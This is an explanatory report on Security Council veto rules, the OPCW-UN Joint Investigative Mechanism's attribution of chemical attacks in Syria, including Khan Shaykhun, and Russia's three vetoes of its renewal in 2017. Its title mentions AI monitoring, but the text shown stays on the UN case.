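# Russia's vetoes of the Syria chemical weapons inquiry and the North Korea sanctions panel, and what they imply for AI monitoring

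## How the Security Council creates, renews and ends monitoring bodies

The UN Charter gives the United Nations Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council can require states to apply sanctions, and since the 1990s it has regularly set up groups of independent experts to find out who breaks them. Russia has more than once used its veto to close a body that investigated for the Council, including two concerned with weapons of mass destruction. In October and November 2017 it vetoed three drafts that would have extended the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), which identified the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. On 28 March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. One state could do this because of the Council's voting rules and the way the Council writes mandates,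 which set a body's tasks, powers and duration.

### Votes, vetoes and abstentions

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, which the United Nations' *Voting System* reproduces, each member has one vote and a decision needs nine votes in favour. The threshold was seven out of eleven until the Council grew in August 1965, according to the United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's practice. On every matter except procedure, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a permanent member can veto a draft by voting against it, even if the other 14 members support it.

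The Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although the phrase, read literally, would require all five to vote in favour. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to stop it can therefore abstain, and the draft can still pass with nine votes in favour. SCProcedure, a website that updates a standard book on the Council's procedure, gives the extreme case of resolution 2504 (2020), which passed although four of the five permanent members abstained. China abstained on all three of the 2017 drafts on the JIM and on the North Korea draft of March 2024. If Russia had also abstained, each would have passed with at least eleven votes.

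The nine-vote threshold also matters, though less visibly. The five permanent members need the votes of at least four elected members to adopt anything, and any seven members can defeat a draft by not voting for it.

SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) counts 155 vetoes by Russia (114 of them as the Soviet Union), 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 21 by China and 18 by France, up to 18 September 2025. Neither the United Kingdom nor France has cast one since 1989. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but mainly on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may vote on the future of a sanctions panel even while the panel is examining that member's conduct.

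Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no veto applies to them. They cover matters such as setting the agenda, suspending a meeting or inviting a speaker. *In Hindsight* (2018), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, counted 21 procedural votes between 1990 and 2017. Eighteen motions passed, 17 of them despite a negative vote from at least one permanent member.

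The Council held both a procedural and a substantive vote on 24 October 2017. Russia first moved to postpone the meeting but lost, with four votes in favour, eight against and three abstentions, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. The Council then voted on a draft to extend the JIM for a year. Eleven members supported it and two opposed it, and it failed because one of the two was Russia. The North Korea meeting of 28 March 2024 also opened with a procedural vote, which Russia requested although nobody opposed the agenda. Sievers and Daws (2025) write in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* that Russia was apparently protesting against the Council's refusal, three days earlier, to meet on the anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

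### Why the veto covers investigations

Article 29 of the Charter allows the Council to set up "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary for the performance of its functions", meaning bodies that do part of its work. The article appears under the heading "Procedure", which might suggest that nine votes are enough to create an investigating body, even if a permanent member objects.

The great powers had ruled out most of that argument before the Council first met. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, where states negotiated the Charter, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China issued a joint statement on how they understood the voting rules, and France subscribed to it. An earlier volume of the United Nations' *Article 27* reprints the text. The four governments listed the creation of "bodies or agencies" among procedural matters, but they treated a decision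 to investigate as non-procedural. They reasoned that an investigation might aggravate a situation, and that it might start a "chain of events" that would end with the Council having to use its enforcement powers. They did not think a permanent member could be expected to take on such an obligation because of a decision it had not agreed to.

These two parts of the statement came into conflict in 1948. After the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, the Council considered a draft that would have appointed a sub-committee to hear evidence. Supporters argued that this was procedural because it created a subsidiary organ. Opponents replied that a body set up to take testimony was an investigation. The Council's president, the French representative, took the broad view of what counts as an investigation. Nine members voted for the draft and two against, but one of the two was a permanent member,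 so the draft failed.

Under the 1945 statement, deciding whether a matter is procedural also requires the permanent members' agreement. A permanent member can therefore veto the claim that a draft is procedural and then veto the draft itself, which is known as the double veto. In 1949 the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, recommended that the Council treat the establishment of subsidiary organs as procedural. The Council has not followed this recommendation for sanctions monitoring. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) states that establishing or renewing an expert body is a substantive decision, which any permanent member may veto.

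### The sanction, the committee and the experts

News reports on a veto often confuse the sanction, the committee that oversees it and the experts who investigate breaches. A sanction is a legal duty on states, such as the ban on buying arms from North Korea. A sanctions committee consists of representatives of all 15 Council members. It administers the measures and, unless the Council does so itself, decides which people and companies go on the list of targets. The experts serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They collect information, investigate suspected breaches and recommend names for the list. By Kapoor's count, there were 14 sanctions committees in June 2024, and nine expert bodies served ten of them.

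Kapoor traces the use of outside experts to the 1990s, when the committees struggled to follow what was happening to their embargoes from New York. In 1995 the Council set up a commission of inquiry into breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda, which hardly anyone had enforced until then. In 1999 Robert Fowler, who had chaired the committee on Angola, proposed expert panels to trace the arms, oil, diamonds and money of the rebel group UNITA. The resulting report of March 2000 named private companies and sitting heads of state in Africa and Europe. Later panels followed its model.

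The experts cannot summon witnesses or compel states to hand over documents, and in 2016 the North Korea panel reported that UN members had not answered about 40 per cent of its requests. The UN hires the experts as consultants, usually for a year at a time, without the paid leave or medical insurance its regular staff receive. The short contracts are meant to protect their independence, but critics say the terms of employment put off good candidates.

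Sanctions, the committee that oversees them and the experts who monitor them can end together or separately. In May 2016 the Council lifted the last sanctions on Liberia and, in the same resolution, dissolved the committee and its panel, as the United Nations' *Sanctions and Other Committees* records. When a renewal is vetoed, only the parts of the arrangement that have an expiry date lapse. On North Korea, the Council created the committee in 2006 to oversee the sanctions it had imposed after a nuclear test, and diplomats call it the 1718 Committee after the number of the resolution. The Council added the experts in 2009. Their mandate ended on 30 April 2024, but Davenport (2024), in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, points out that the committee continued and states still had a legal duty to apply the sanctions. When Russia vetoed a renewal on Mali in August 2023, the travel ban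 and asset freeze lapsed along with the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored them.

### Fact-finding and attribution

The JIM did not work under a sanctions committee, and the prohibition behind its work came from a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Convention. It verifies the destruction of stocks, inspects chemical plants and investigates alleged attacks. The parties to the Convention are the OPCW's member states, and they run it through its own governing bodies, including an Executive Council. The OPCW is not a subsidiary organ of the Security Council, so it does not need the Security Council to renew it.

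The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria had to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons. By early 2015 it had found, with a high degree of confidence, repeated and systematic use of chlorine. It could not identify who had used the chlorine, a step known as attribution. The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* notes that the mission "is not mandated to reach conclusions about attributing responsibility".

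The Council created the JIM with that resolution. Its mandate, as restated in a European Union decision (European Union, 2015), was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the individuals, groups or governments that had carried out, organised, sponsored or otherwise taken part in chemical attacks. It could investigate only incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that the use of chemicals was certain or likely.

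The two tasks draw on much of the same evidence, such as samples, witnesses and munition fragments, but identifying the perpetrator is far more politically contentious. A government can accept that chlorine killed people in a village and still blame its enemies. Once an official inquiry has named that government as responsible, its allies on the Council have to defend or abandon it. Sanctions panels face the same difficulty, but they have to do both tasks themselves, because a report on a smuggled cargo is of little use unless it identifies who shipped it.

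### From creation to renewal

The North Korea panel's first year shows the usual course of a mandate. On 12 June 2009, less than three weeks after a North Korean nuclear test, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1874, which is printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms* (2009). The Council asked the Secretary-General to create a group of up to seven experts "for an initial period of one year". The experts were to work under the sanctions committee's direction and deliver an interim report within 90 days of the resolution's adoption and a final report at least 30 days before their mandate ended.

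The panel's timetable was optimistic. Security Council Report's *June 2010 Monthly Forecast* (2010) notes that the Secretary-General appointed the experts on 12 August 2009, two months into their one-year mandate. They submitted their interim report two months late, on 11 November, and their final report just in time, on 12 May 2010. The Council then renewed the panel by resolution 1928 in a three-minute meeting (United Nations, 2010).

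Most expert bodies' mandates come up for renewal every year. The Council may rewrite a mandate when renewing it or extend it unchanged, which diplomats call a technical rollover. A panel's final report is due shortly before its mandate expires, so members vote on the panel's future soon after receiving its latest findings, including any about themselves or their partners.

If the Council adopts nothing by the expiry date, the mandate ends. A permanent member can therefore end a monitoring body by vetoing its renewal, even though a veto can only prevent a decision. To close the North Korea panel in the middle of a mandate, Russia would have needed a new resolution, with nine votes in favour and no veto from the United States, the United Kingdom or France, and it had no prospect of getting one. At the expiry date, the panel's supporters were the ones who needed a new resolution, and Russia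 could block it alone.

Russia voted to create both the North Korea panel in 2009 and the Syria inquiry (the JIM) in 2015, and both votes were unanimous. Eleven Council members voted to renew the JIM in October 2017, and thirteen voted to renew the panel in March 2024, but Russia vetoed both renewals. In 1945 the great powers had defended the veto by arguing that none of them should have to bear the consequences of an investigation it had not agreed to. Russia had agreed to these two bodies, but in practice a permanent member's consent lasts only until the next expiry date, when it can end a body it helped create by vetoing the renewal.

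## Attributing chemical attacks in Syria: the Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017

The Fact-Finding Mission could not name perpetrators, so in August 2015 the UN Security Council passed resolution 2235, which gave the JIM one year to do so. The resolution required the Syrian government and every other party in the country to give the JIM full access to any places, people and materials it considered relevant, including in areas the government did not control. The Fact-Finding Mission had to give the JIM all its evidence. The Council asked other states only to cooperate and share what they knew.

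The mechanism's first year began on 24 September 2015, but it spent the autumn hiring staff, finding secure offices and agreeing terms with the OPCW. Investigators first opened the Fact-Finding Mission's files in December. Virginia Gamba of Argentina headed the three-member Leadership Panel, with deputies from Albania and Germany. The investigators worked in The Hague and the political staff in New York.

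### How the JIM chose cases and weighed evidence

The UN had guidelines for investigating whether chemical weapons had been used, but none for identifying who had used them. The Leadership Panel wrote its own rules and set them out in the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016). The JIM would not act as a court and could not determine criminal liability. It would name a party only if the evidence reached one of three levels. "Overwhelming" meant highly convincing evidence, "substantial" meant very solid evidence, and "sufficient", the lowest level, meant credible and reliable evidence that a party was involved. If the evidence fell short of that, the JIM would tell the Council so. The definitions leave much to judgement, and the JIM worded its later conclusions, including the one on Khan Shaykhun, in terms of the lowest level.

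The JIM took its cases from the Fact-Finding Mission, so it could not investigate the best-known attack of the war, the large-scale use of sarin at Ghouta in 2013, which a separate UN investigation had confirmed. The mission's reports mentioned 116 alleged incidents in 2014 and 2015, according to *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, a study by the Indian defence research institute IDSA. The JIM screened the eligible incidents by severity, type of munition, delivery method and amount of information available. It chose nine, eight involving chlorine and one sulfur mustard, a blistering agent.

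For each case, investigators tried to establish the time, the weather, the point of impact, the munition, the means of delivery, the damage and the medical effects. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Third report* (2016) records that by August 2016 they had more than 8,500 pages of documents, transcripts of over 200 interviews and more than 450 videos. Four outside forensic and defence institutes checked whether footage was genuine, worked out where and when it was filmed, and modelled how chlorine would have spread. Fourteen states supplied information on particular cases, which the JIM tried to confirm independently. It also looked for circular reporting, in which several accounts seem to agree but all come from one source. It did not re-examine the Fact-Finding Mission's sources or methods, so any flaw in the mission's work could carry over into the JIM's.

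In practice, investigators had less access than the Council had ordered. The fighting kept them away from the attack sites, and they could not force anyone to talk or hand over documents. The Syrian government did not provide the flight logs they repeatedly requested. Some attacks were two years old. Local people had often moved the munition remnants before anyone documented them, and in some cases someone appeared to have brought remnants from elsewhere and placed them at the alleged point of impact. The JIM itself reported these problems a year before Russia made similar complaints about Khan Shaykhun.

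### The first nine cases

Chlorine was hard to trace to a user because every party in Syria had access to it for purifying water and for industry. Attribution in the chlorine cases therefore depended on how the gas was delivered. Witnesses in most cases described aircraft, and the remnants pointed to barrel bombs, improvised devices that experts estimated weighed 350 to 400 kilograms. The JIM believed that only a helicopter could deliver a device of that weight and design.

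The government told investigators that it had controlled Syrian airspace at the time, but it had lost six airbases. At one of them, Taftanaz, it had left 15 helicopters, nine of which it considered operational. The JIM found no evidence that opposition groups had flown helicopters at the times and places in question. It also thought it very unlikely that any aircraft could have operated over western Syria without the government's air defences detecting or destroying it. So if a barrel bomb released the chlorine, the Syrian armed forces almost certainly dropped it.

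The case at Sarmin, in Idlib province, shows how the JIM weighed evidence. On 16 March 2015 a device fell through the ventilation shaft of a house and released a gas with the characteristics of chlorine, killing all six members of the family inside. The damage was consistent with a heavy object falling from a great height and not with a high-explosive blast. Witnesses reported a helicopter, and other sources confirmed their accounts. The government told the JIM that its forces had not flown that day but offered no records to support this. At Talmenes, where chlorine affected many people in April 2014, the government blamed a projectile that an opposition group had fired from the ground. The JIM rejected this explanation because it did not fit the structural damage.

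The JIM attributed the mustard attack to Islamic State (ISIL). About 50 artillery shells, several of them filled with sulfur mustard, hit the town of Marea on 21 August 2015. The shells came from an area that ISIL held, and the JIM concluded that no other group had the means and the motive.

The JIM was slower to reach conclusions in other cases. By August 2016 it had established that a Syrian helicopter dropped a device at Qmenas, but not whether the device held chlorine or explosives. It attributed the attack to the government only after further work that autumn. At Kafr Zita, the government confirmed an air strike on 18 April 2014 and told the JIM that a green gas had escaped from the house that was hit. The JIM still did not attribute the attack, because it could not link the munition remnants to the point of impact. For two incidents at Al-Tamanah, it found the evidence too thin or contradictory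 to reach a conclusion, and some witnesses denied that anyone had ever used chemicals in the village. An inquiry set on blaming the government would probably have attributed more of these attacks to it.

The JIM investigated two more attacks in 2017 and attributed both. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, lists six attributions in all:

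| Place | Date | Agent | Party the JIM held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

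### The delayed renewal of 2016

The JIM first named the Syrian government in August 2016, shortly before its original one-year mandate ran out. The Council did not agree on a full renewal in time. In October it unanimously extended the mandate by just under three weeks, to 18 November, according to UN News' *Security Council extends mandate of UN-OPCW body on chemical weapons use* (2016). Resolution 2319 then extended the mandate for a year and encouraged the JIM to exchange information with the UN's counter-terrorism and non-proliferation bodies.

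The JIM's mandate had survived, but many of its staff had left. Three Council members described the disruption when the next renewal was debated in October 2017, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The British ambassador said that staff had left and that the JIM had been unable to operate for some months. Elbio Rosselli of Uruguay put the gap at six months and said investigators needed to know whether they would still have a job in a month. Kazakhstan's ambassador said the work had lost momentum. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, replied that sympathy for the staff and their families was not a matter for the Council.

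By October 2017 all three members of the Leadership Panel were also new, including its head, Edmond Mulet. The interruption may not have delayed the two remaining cases, because the JIM could not start on either until the Fact-Finding Mission had reported, and the Secretary-General sent the mission's reports to the Council only in May and June 2017.

The Syrian government had reported the first of these cases, a mustard attack that injured two women in the village of Umm Hawsh, north of Aleppo. The JIM determined that the improvised mortar shells had a range of one to two kilometres and had most likely come from the east or south-east. Only ISIL and the Syrian Democratic Forces were that close. The Syrian Democratic Forces held the village, ISIL was attacking it from three sides, and the JIM had already found that ISIL had used mustard at Marea. The JIM, which did not visit the village, held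 ISIL responsible.

### What tied the sarin at Khan Shaykhun to the government

Khan Shaykhun, a town of about 16,000 people in Idlib, was controlled in April 2017 by armed groups that included the Nusrah Front, which the UN lists as a terrorist organisation. On the morning of 4 April, the nerve agent sarin killed about 100 people there and injured at least 200 more, by the Fact-Finding Mission's count. The mission's report, OPCW (2017), established that the victims had been exposed to "sarin or a sarin-like substance". The mission thought the release probably began at a crater in a road in the north of the town.

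The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism published its findings in its *Seventh report* on 26 October 2017. Investigators had started with eight possible explanations, including some suggested by states, and narrowed them to three: an aircraft dropped a chemical bomb, someone set off a device on the road to stage an attack and blame the government, or a conventional air strike hit a store of toxic chemicals. They found nothing to support the third. A building that public statements had described as an ammunition depot appeared to be a medical post, and samples the Syrian government took from a bombed house at another site contained no sarin.

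The two sides agreed on more about the crater than their public dispute suggested. The Syrian government accepted that there was sarin in it. Its theory was that someone had placed a 25-litre container of sarin on the road with up to ten kilograms of explosive.

Three forensic and defence institutes and two independent explosives experts examined images of the crater for the JIM. The crater was about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep. A surface explosion large enough to make it should have sprayed fragments and damaged its surroundings, yet a metal cabinet three to five metres away showed no significant impacts. There was no raised rim, the pavement had few cracks, and pieces of metal lay deep in the hole. The experts thought a heavy, probably liquid-filled object had struck the road at high speed, and one estimated its mass at 300 to 450 kilograms. Satellite images from the day before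 showed no crater.

Two pieces of metal in the crater supported this. One was a filler cap with two closure plugs. According to information the JIM received, its design matched only Syrian chemical bombs. The other was a fragment whose size and thickness suggested that it came from the casing of a bomb 300 to 500 millimetres in diameter.

The chemistry gave the most direct link to the government. Sarin of the kind found at Khan Shaykhun is made by mixing the precursor methylphosphonyl difluoride, or DF, with an alcohol. Impurities in the DF carry through into the sarin, so they can show where the DF came from. The OPCW had kept samples of Syria's DF from the declared stockpile it removed in 2014. The JIM had a laboratory compare five of them with samples from the town. All contained phosphorus hexafluoride, which forms when a producer makes DF with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that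 is difficult to handle outside a chemical plant. Two of the stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made sarin from DF with that impurity, it obtained two more types of by-product, both of which were also in the samples from Khan Shaykhun. The JIM concluded that the DF had "very likely" come from Syria.

It added that this identified the origin of the precursor, not the people who released the sarin. An armed group might in theory have obtained government DF, so the case against the government needed both the chemistry to connect the sarin to the stockpile and the crater to show that the sarin had fallen from the air.

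The JIM also argued that the quantity of sarin pointed to a bomb, since traces remained at the crater ten days later. It calculated that a bomb holding 150 to 250 litres would leave 10 to 15 per cent of its contents on the ground, a larger amount than a 25-litre device would leave. This argument is less convincing, because the figures imply a deposit of 15 to 37.5 litres and the JIM did not state what share of its 25 litres a device on the road would have left.

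### The weak points in the evidence

The flight data were the weakest part of the case. France and the United States had published information that a Syrian Su-22 had taken off from the Sha'irat airbase and flown over the town at 6.37 and 6.46 a.m. The Syrian logbooks recorded two missions at about the right time, but against targets 8 and 18 kilometres from the town. One of the pilots told the JIM that he had come no closer than seven to nine kilometres, and the government reported the other missing in action. A map showed an aircraft passing within about five kilometres. A weapons expert thought a pilot could hit the town from such distances, depending on altitude, speed and course.

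The JIM said it had found nothing specific to confirm whether a Su-22 from Sha'irat had attacked Khan Shaykhun. Two authentic videos, filmed between 6.42 and 6.52, showed plumes over the town and recorded the sound of an aircraft and explosions, but none of the plumes rose from the crater. From these and other accounts, the JIM concluded that aircraft had bombed the town that morning and that a Syrian aircraft had been close by. In April the Syrian government had twice announced that it had bombed the town with conventional weapons around noon, but an air force representative later told the JIM that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

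Nobody from the JIM visited the crater. People had disturbed it after the attack and then filled it with concrete, and Mulet and his colleagues decided that what remained did not justify the danger of entering a combat zone controlled by the Nusrah Front. They also feared for the people who had talked to them. They acknowledged that a visit would have been valuable, though less so as time passed. Nobody recovered the bomb's tail fin, and the filler cap and other fragments had reached analysts through people the JIM could not identify and without a chain of custody, a record of everyone who had handled them. The JIM accepted that this reduced the fragments' value as evidence.

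The JIM had medical records for 247 patients and put the release of sarin between 6.30 and 7.00 a.m. In 57 cases the records gave admission times of 6.00, 6.20 or 6.40, which the JIM counted as before the attack. They also appeared to place ten patients in a hospital 125 kilometres away at 7.00 and another 42 in a hospital 30 kilometres away at the same time. The JIM did not investigate these discrepancies and could not tell whether they resulted from staging or from poor record-keeping in chaotic conditions. Its failure to investigate them is harder to excuse than its failure to visit the site, since some of the facilities that treated victims were in a neighbouring country. Careless or inflated records would mainly affect the casualty count, but admissions that actually took place before 6.30 would contradict the JIM's timing of the attack.

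The evidence had other oddities. In one pair of samples, the urine tested positive for a breakdown product of sarin while the blood tested negative, a combination that medical experts called impossible. The JIM attributed this to contamination during sampling. Videos showed rescuers hosing down patients indiscriminately and giving heart massage to a man lying face down. One witness woke to explosions at about 7.00 and insisted that no aircraft had been overhead. The JIM thought poor training and confusion might explain the irregularities in the rescue and the medical records, but it also accepted that people might have tried to make the scene look worse for the media. It judged that none of this outweighed the rest of the evidence and declared itself "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible.

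### The objections from Russia and Syria

Russia disputed the finding within a week, when Mikhail Ulyanov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, attacked it at a press conference in Moscow on 2 November (Sanders-Zakre 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). Russia then put its complaints into a draft resolution, which the Council considered on 16 November. The draft expressed regret over the lack of site visits and of a full chain of custody, and asked for investigators to go to Khan Shaykhun and Sha'irat, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*. Nebenzia compared the affair to the American case for war against Iraq nearly 15 years earlier. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, objected to reliance on false witnesses and on information from terrorist groups.

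Bolivia, China and Egypt, like Russia and Syria, wanted better methods. Bolivia had asked for field visits and saw technical inconsistencies in the report. China wanted the JIM to overcome the obstacles to visiting sites, and Egypt called for excavation and sampling at the sites.

Mulet had already answered the general charge when he briefed the Council on 7 November. He said the JIM had "sufficient evidence of a credible and reliable nature", according to *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017), a UN News report republished by SCM, a Syrian press-freedom organisation. The seventh report contained a more specific reply about the airbase. A team had gone to Sha'irat in October to inspect logbooks, question staff and photograph munitions. It took no samples because it saw little chance of finding traces of a single chemical bomb on a base of about ten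 square kilometres without knowing where to look.

The complaint about witnesses has some merit, because the JIM could not question residents at the scene or offer them protection. But it interviewed Syrian officials and airbase personnel as well as residents, doctors, rescue workers and commanders of armed groups, and its main conclusion did not rest on their memories. The missing chain of custody weakens the filler cap evidence much more than the crater analysis, which experts based on authenticated images. Anyone staging the attack would also have had to obtain sarin with the same impurities as the government's stockpile and blow a hole in a road without marking a cabinet a few metres away.

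The JIM had not visited Umm Hawsh either, yet the Russian draft, as summarised by the United Nations, included no request for a visit there. The difference may reflect the scale of the two attacks, but it also fits British ambassador Matthew Rycroft's accusation that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed its Syrian ally.

A government could doubt the report and still support the JIM. Ethiopia's ambassador, Tekeda Alemu, had reservations about the report's conclusions but voted to renew the mandate. Egypt's ambassador wanted the Council to decide on the extension separately from the reports' contents. Russia, however, had insisted since October that the Council read and discuss the Khan Shaykhun findings before deciding whether the JIM would continue.

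## The three Russian vetoes of October and November 2017

The JIM's mandate ran until 17 November 2017, and its report on Khan Shaykhun was due on 26 October. The United States wanted the Council to decide whether to extend the mandate before the report came out, while Russia wanted to read the report first. Between 24 October and 17 November the Council voted on four drafts. Russia vetoed three of them, and the other, which Russia had written, won only four votes.

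### 24 October: a vote two days before the report

The American draft reached all Council members on 18 October and was ready for a vote after one negotiating session two days later, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on the Syria Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017). The UN Security Council's October *Draft resolution* (2017) lists 41 sponsors, most of them European. The draft was a technical rollover that would have extended the JIM for another year without new conditions.

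Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, asked the Council to adjourn until 7 November. He argued that the report should come first, then a discussion, then the extension. According to the United Nations, he said that waiting would do no harm because the JIM would keep working in the meantime, and that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt. The American and British delegates replied that the JIM needed an early decision to avoid another interruption like the one in 2016. Rycroft, the British ambassador, called the Russian proposal a cynical attempt to link the mandate to the report. He thought that voting before the Council knew the findings would avoid politicising the JIM.

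The Council rejected the adjournment, and Russia vetoed the draft. Bolivia also voted against it, but its ambassador, Sacha Llorentty Solíz, called his vote an appeal for unity and said he did not oppose the JIM. He asked why anyone would put a draft to the vote knowing that Russia would veto it. The question was fair, because an adjournment to 7 November would still have left ten days to renew the mandate. The sponsors gained little from the failed vote except a public record of who had blocked the renewal.

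### 16 November: two drafts and a dispute over their order

Russia submitted its own draft, with China's support, on 7 November, the day Mulet briefed the Council on the report. The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, said the United States rewrote its text three times over the following days. Both drafts came before the Council on the afternoon of 16 November.

The UN Security Council's *8105th meeting* (2017), a verbatim record, opens with an argument over whether to vote first on the American or the Russian draft resolution. Rule 32 of the Council's rules of procedure gives precedence to the draft submitted first, which was Russia's, but Russia asked to go second. Its ambassador, Nebenzia, argued that going first was a privilege a sponsor could decline. Russia probably also had a tactical reason. Once it had vetoed the American draft, Western members who voted against the Russian one would be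 rejecting the last offer to extend the JIM. Nebenzia's motion lost, with three votes in favour, seven against and five abstentions, and he withdrew the Russian draft.

The Council then voted on the American draft. Eleven members supported it, Russia and Bolivia opposed it, and China and Egypt abstained.

Llorentty Solíz then brought back the Russian draft, having put his support for it on record at the start of the meeting. Under rule 35, a member that has seconded a draft can require a vote on it even after the sponsor withdraws it. The Council suspended the meeting for 20 minutes and then voted on the Russian text as a Bolivian draft, in the order Russia had wanted. Haley accused Bolivia of trying to "pull one over on the entire Council". Llorentty Solíz said he would not apologise for using the rules.

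The draft received four votes, from Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia. Seven members opposed it and four abstained. It was five votes short of the nine it needed, and would have failed even if the United States, the United Kingdom and France had abstained. Nebenzia nevertheless claimed the next day that three permanent members had "effectively vetoed" it.

### How the American and Russian texts differed

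Both drafts would have extended the JIM for a year, though Russia had first proposed six months. Under both, the JIM would also have told the Council when it could not reach a site. They differed on how far the Council should direct the investigators and on what should happen to the findings already published. The table compares the American text, printed in the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2017) of 16 November, with the Russian one, as Nebenzia explained it and the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions* summarised it.

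| Subject | American draft | Russian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | High standards, with the levels of proof the JIM had set for itself | The practice of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the full range of its methods; advice from the Secretary-General within 20 days |
| Site visits | Investigators decide which visits are justified; all parties called on to give access and pause fighting | Investigators work at the site; if they cannot, they hold back their results until they can |
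| Past findings | The Council takes note of them, particularly those of the seventh report | The Council regrets flaws in the methods; Khan Shaykhun stays open and the JIM re-examines Sarmin |
| Non-state actors | The JIM encouraged to exchange information with UN counter-terrorism bodies | The JIM to collect information and report on it every three months |

The rule on site visits would have changed the JIM's work most. If investigators could not publish until they had worked at the attack site, whoever controlled the site could delay attribution indefinitely. At Khan Shaykhun that was a group of armed factions, but elsewhere it could be the Syrian government. Fighting had kept the JIM away from attack sites since its first year, so such a rule would probably have forced it to withhold all six of its attributions, including the two against ISIL.

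Russia had first wanted the JIM to re-evaluate the conclusions of its 2016 reports more widely, then narrowed the request to Sarmin, where a barrel bomb had apparently fallen down a ventilation shaft. Nebenzia found it unbelievable that a bomb dropped from a great height could enter an opening about as wide as itself, and pointed out that the JIM had also called this unlikely. On Khan Shaykhun, he wanted the JIM to visit the town and take samples at the Sha'irat airbase before the Council treated the case as closed.

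He also complained that the JIM had failed to investigate the use of chemicals by non-state actors, which he said the 2016 renewal required. The renewal had only encouraged the JIM to consult other UN bodies on the subject, and the JIM had in any case held ISIL responsible for two attacks.

The United States made concessions in its draft, which acknowledged that Syria had suggested visits to Khan Shaykhun and Sha'irat and called for pauses in the fighting so that investigators could reach sites safely. Nebenzia dismissed the changes as cosmetic. China welcomed several of them but abstained because it thought the draft did too little to improve the JIM's working methods. Both were right that the draft would not have forced the JIM to change. Its new provisions mostly encouraged or called for steps rather than requiring them, and it expressly supported investigations carried out however the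 investigators thought appropriate.

The draft's supporters considered that freedom essential. Haley said the Russian text would let any Council member "micromanage" the JIM, and Ukraine's ambassador, Volodymyr Yelchenko, called it an attempt at sabotage. Nebenzia denied wanting to infringe on the investigators' independence. Some of his demands, such as better site work, were compatible with that independence, but an instruction to reopen a particular case against the Syrian government was much harder to reconcile with it.

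### 17 November: Japan's 30-day extension

Alemu, the Ethiopian ambassador, told the Council on 16 November that it still had a day to save the JIM, and he suggested a technical rollover. Japan proposed a short one the next day.

The Japanese draft would have extended the JIM's mandate for 30 days. It asked the Secretary-General, in coordination with the head of the OPCW, to submit proposals within 20 days for the JIM's structure and methods that reflected Council members' views. Haley said this request was virtually identical to one in the Russian draft and invited her colleagues to compare the two. The Japanese draft did not require the JIM to reopen any case.

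The Council met at 6.20 p.m., less than six hours before the mandate was due to expire. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate* (2017) calls this the fourth failure because it also counts the Russian draft.

Nebenzia had told the other members beforehand that Russia would not accept a short extension. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017), he said no extension was possible until the Council had fixed the JIM's "fundamental shortcomings". He thought Japan was giving the Secretary-General an impossible task, because the members held opposite views on many points. He also refused to extend a body that, in his view, had spent two years rubber-stamping accusations against Syria. He added that the Council could keep discussing how to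 improve the JIM and perhaps revive it later, and that the Russian draft was still on the table.

Sweden asked for informal consultations in the remaining hours, and the members began them shortly after 7 p.m. They did not agree on a renewal, and the mandate ended at midnight. Yelchenko had warned that there would then be no mandate to extend and that any new effort would have to start from scratch.

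### Members that doubted the method but wanted to keep the JIM

A slightly different group of members voted for each of the drafts that received eleven or twelve votes. Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan all had reservations about the JIM's work, but they did not vote as a bloc.

| | Rollover, 24 October | American draft, 16 November | Russian draft, 16 November | 30 days, 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
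| Egypt | Yes | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Abstained | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
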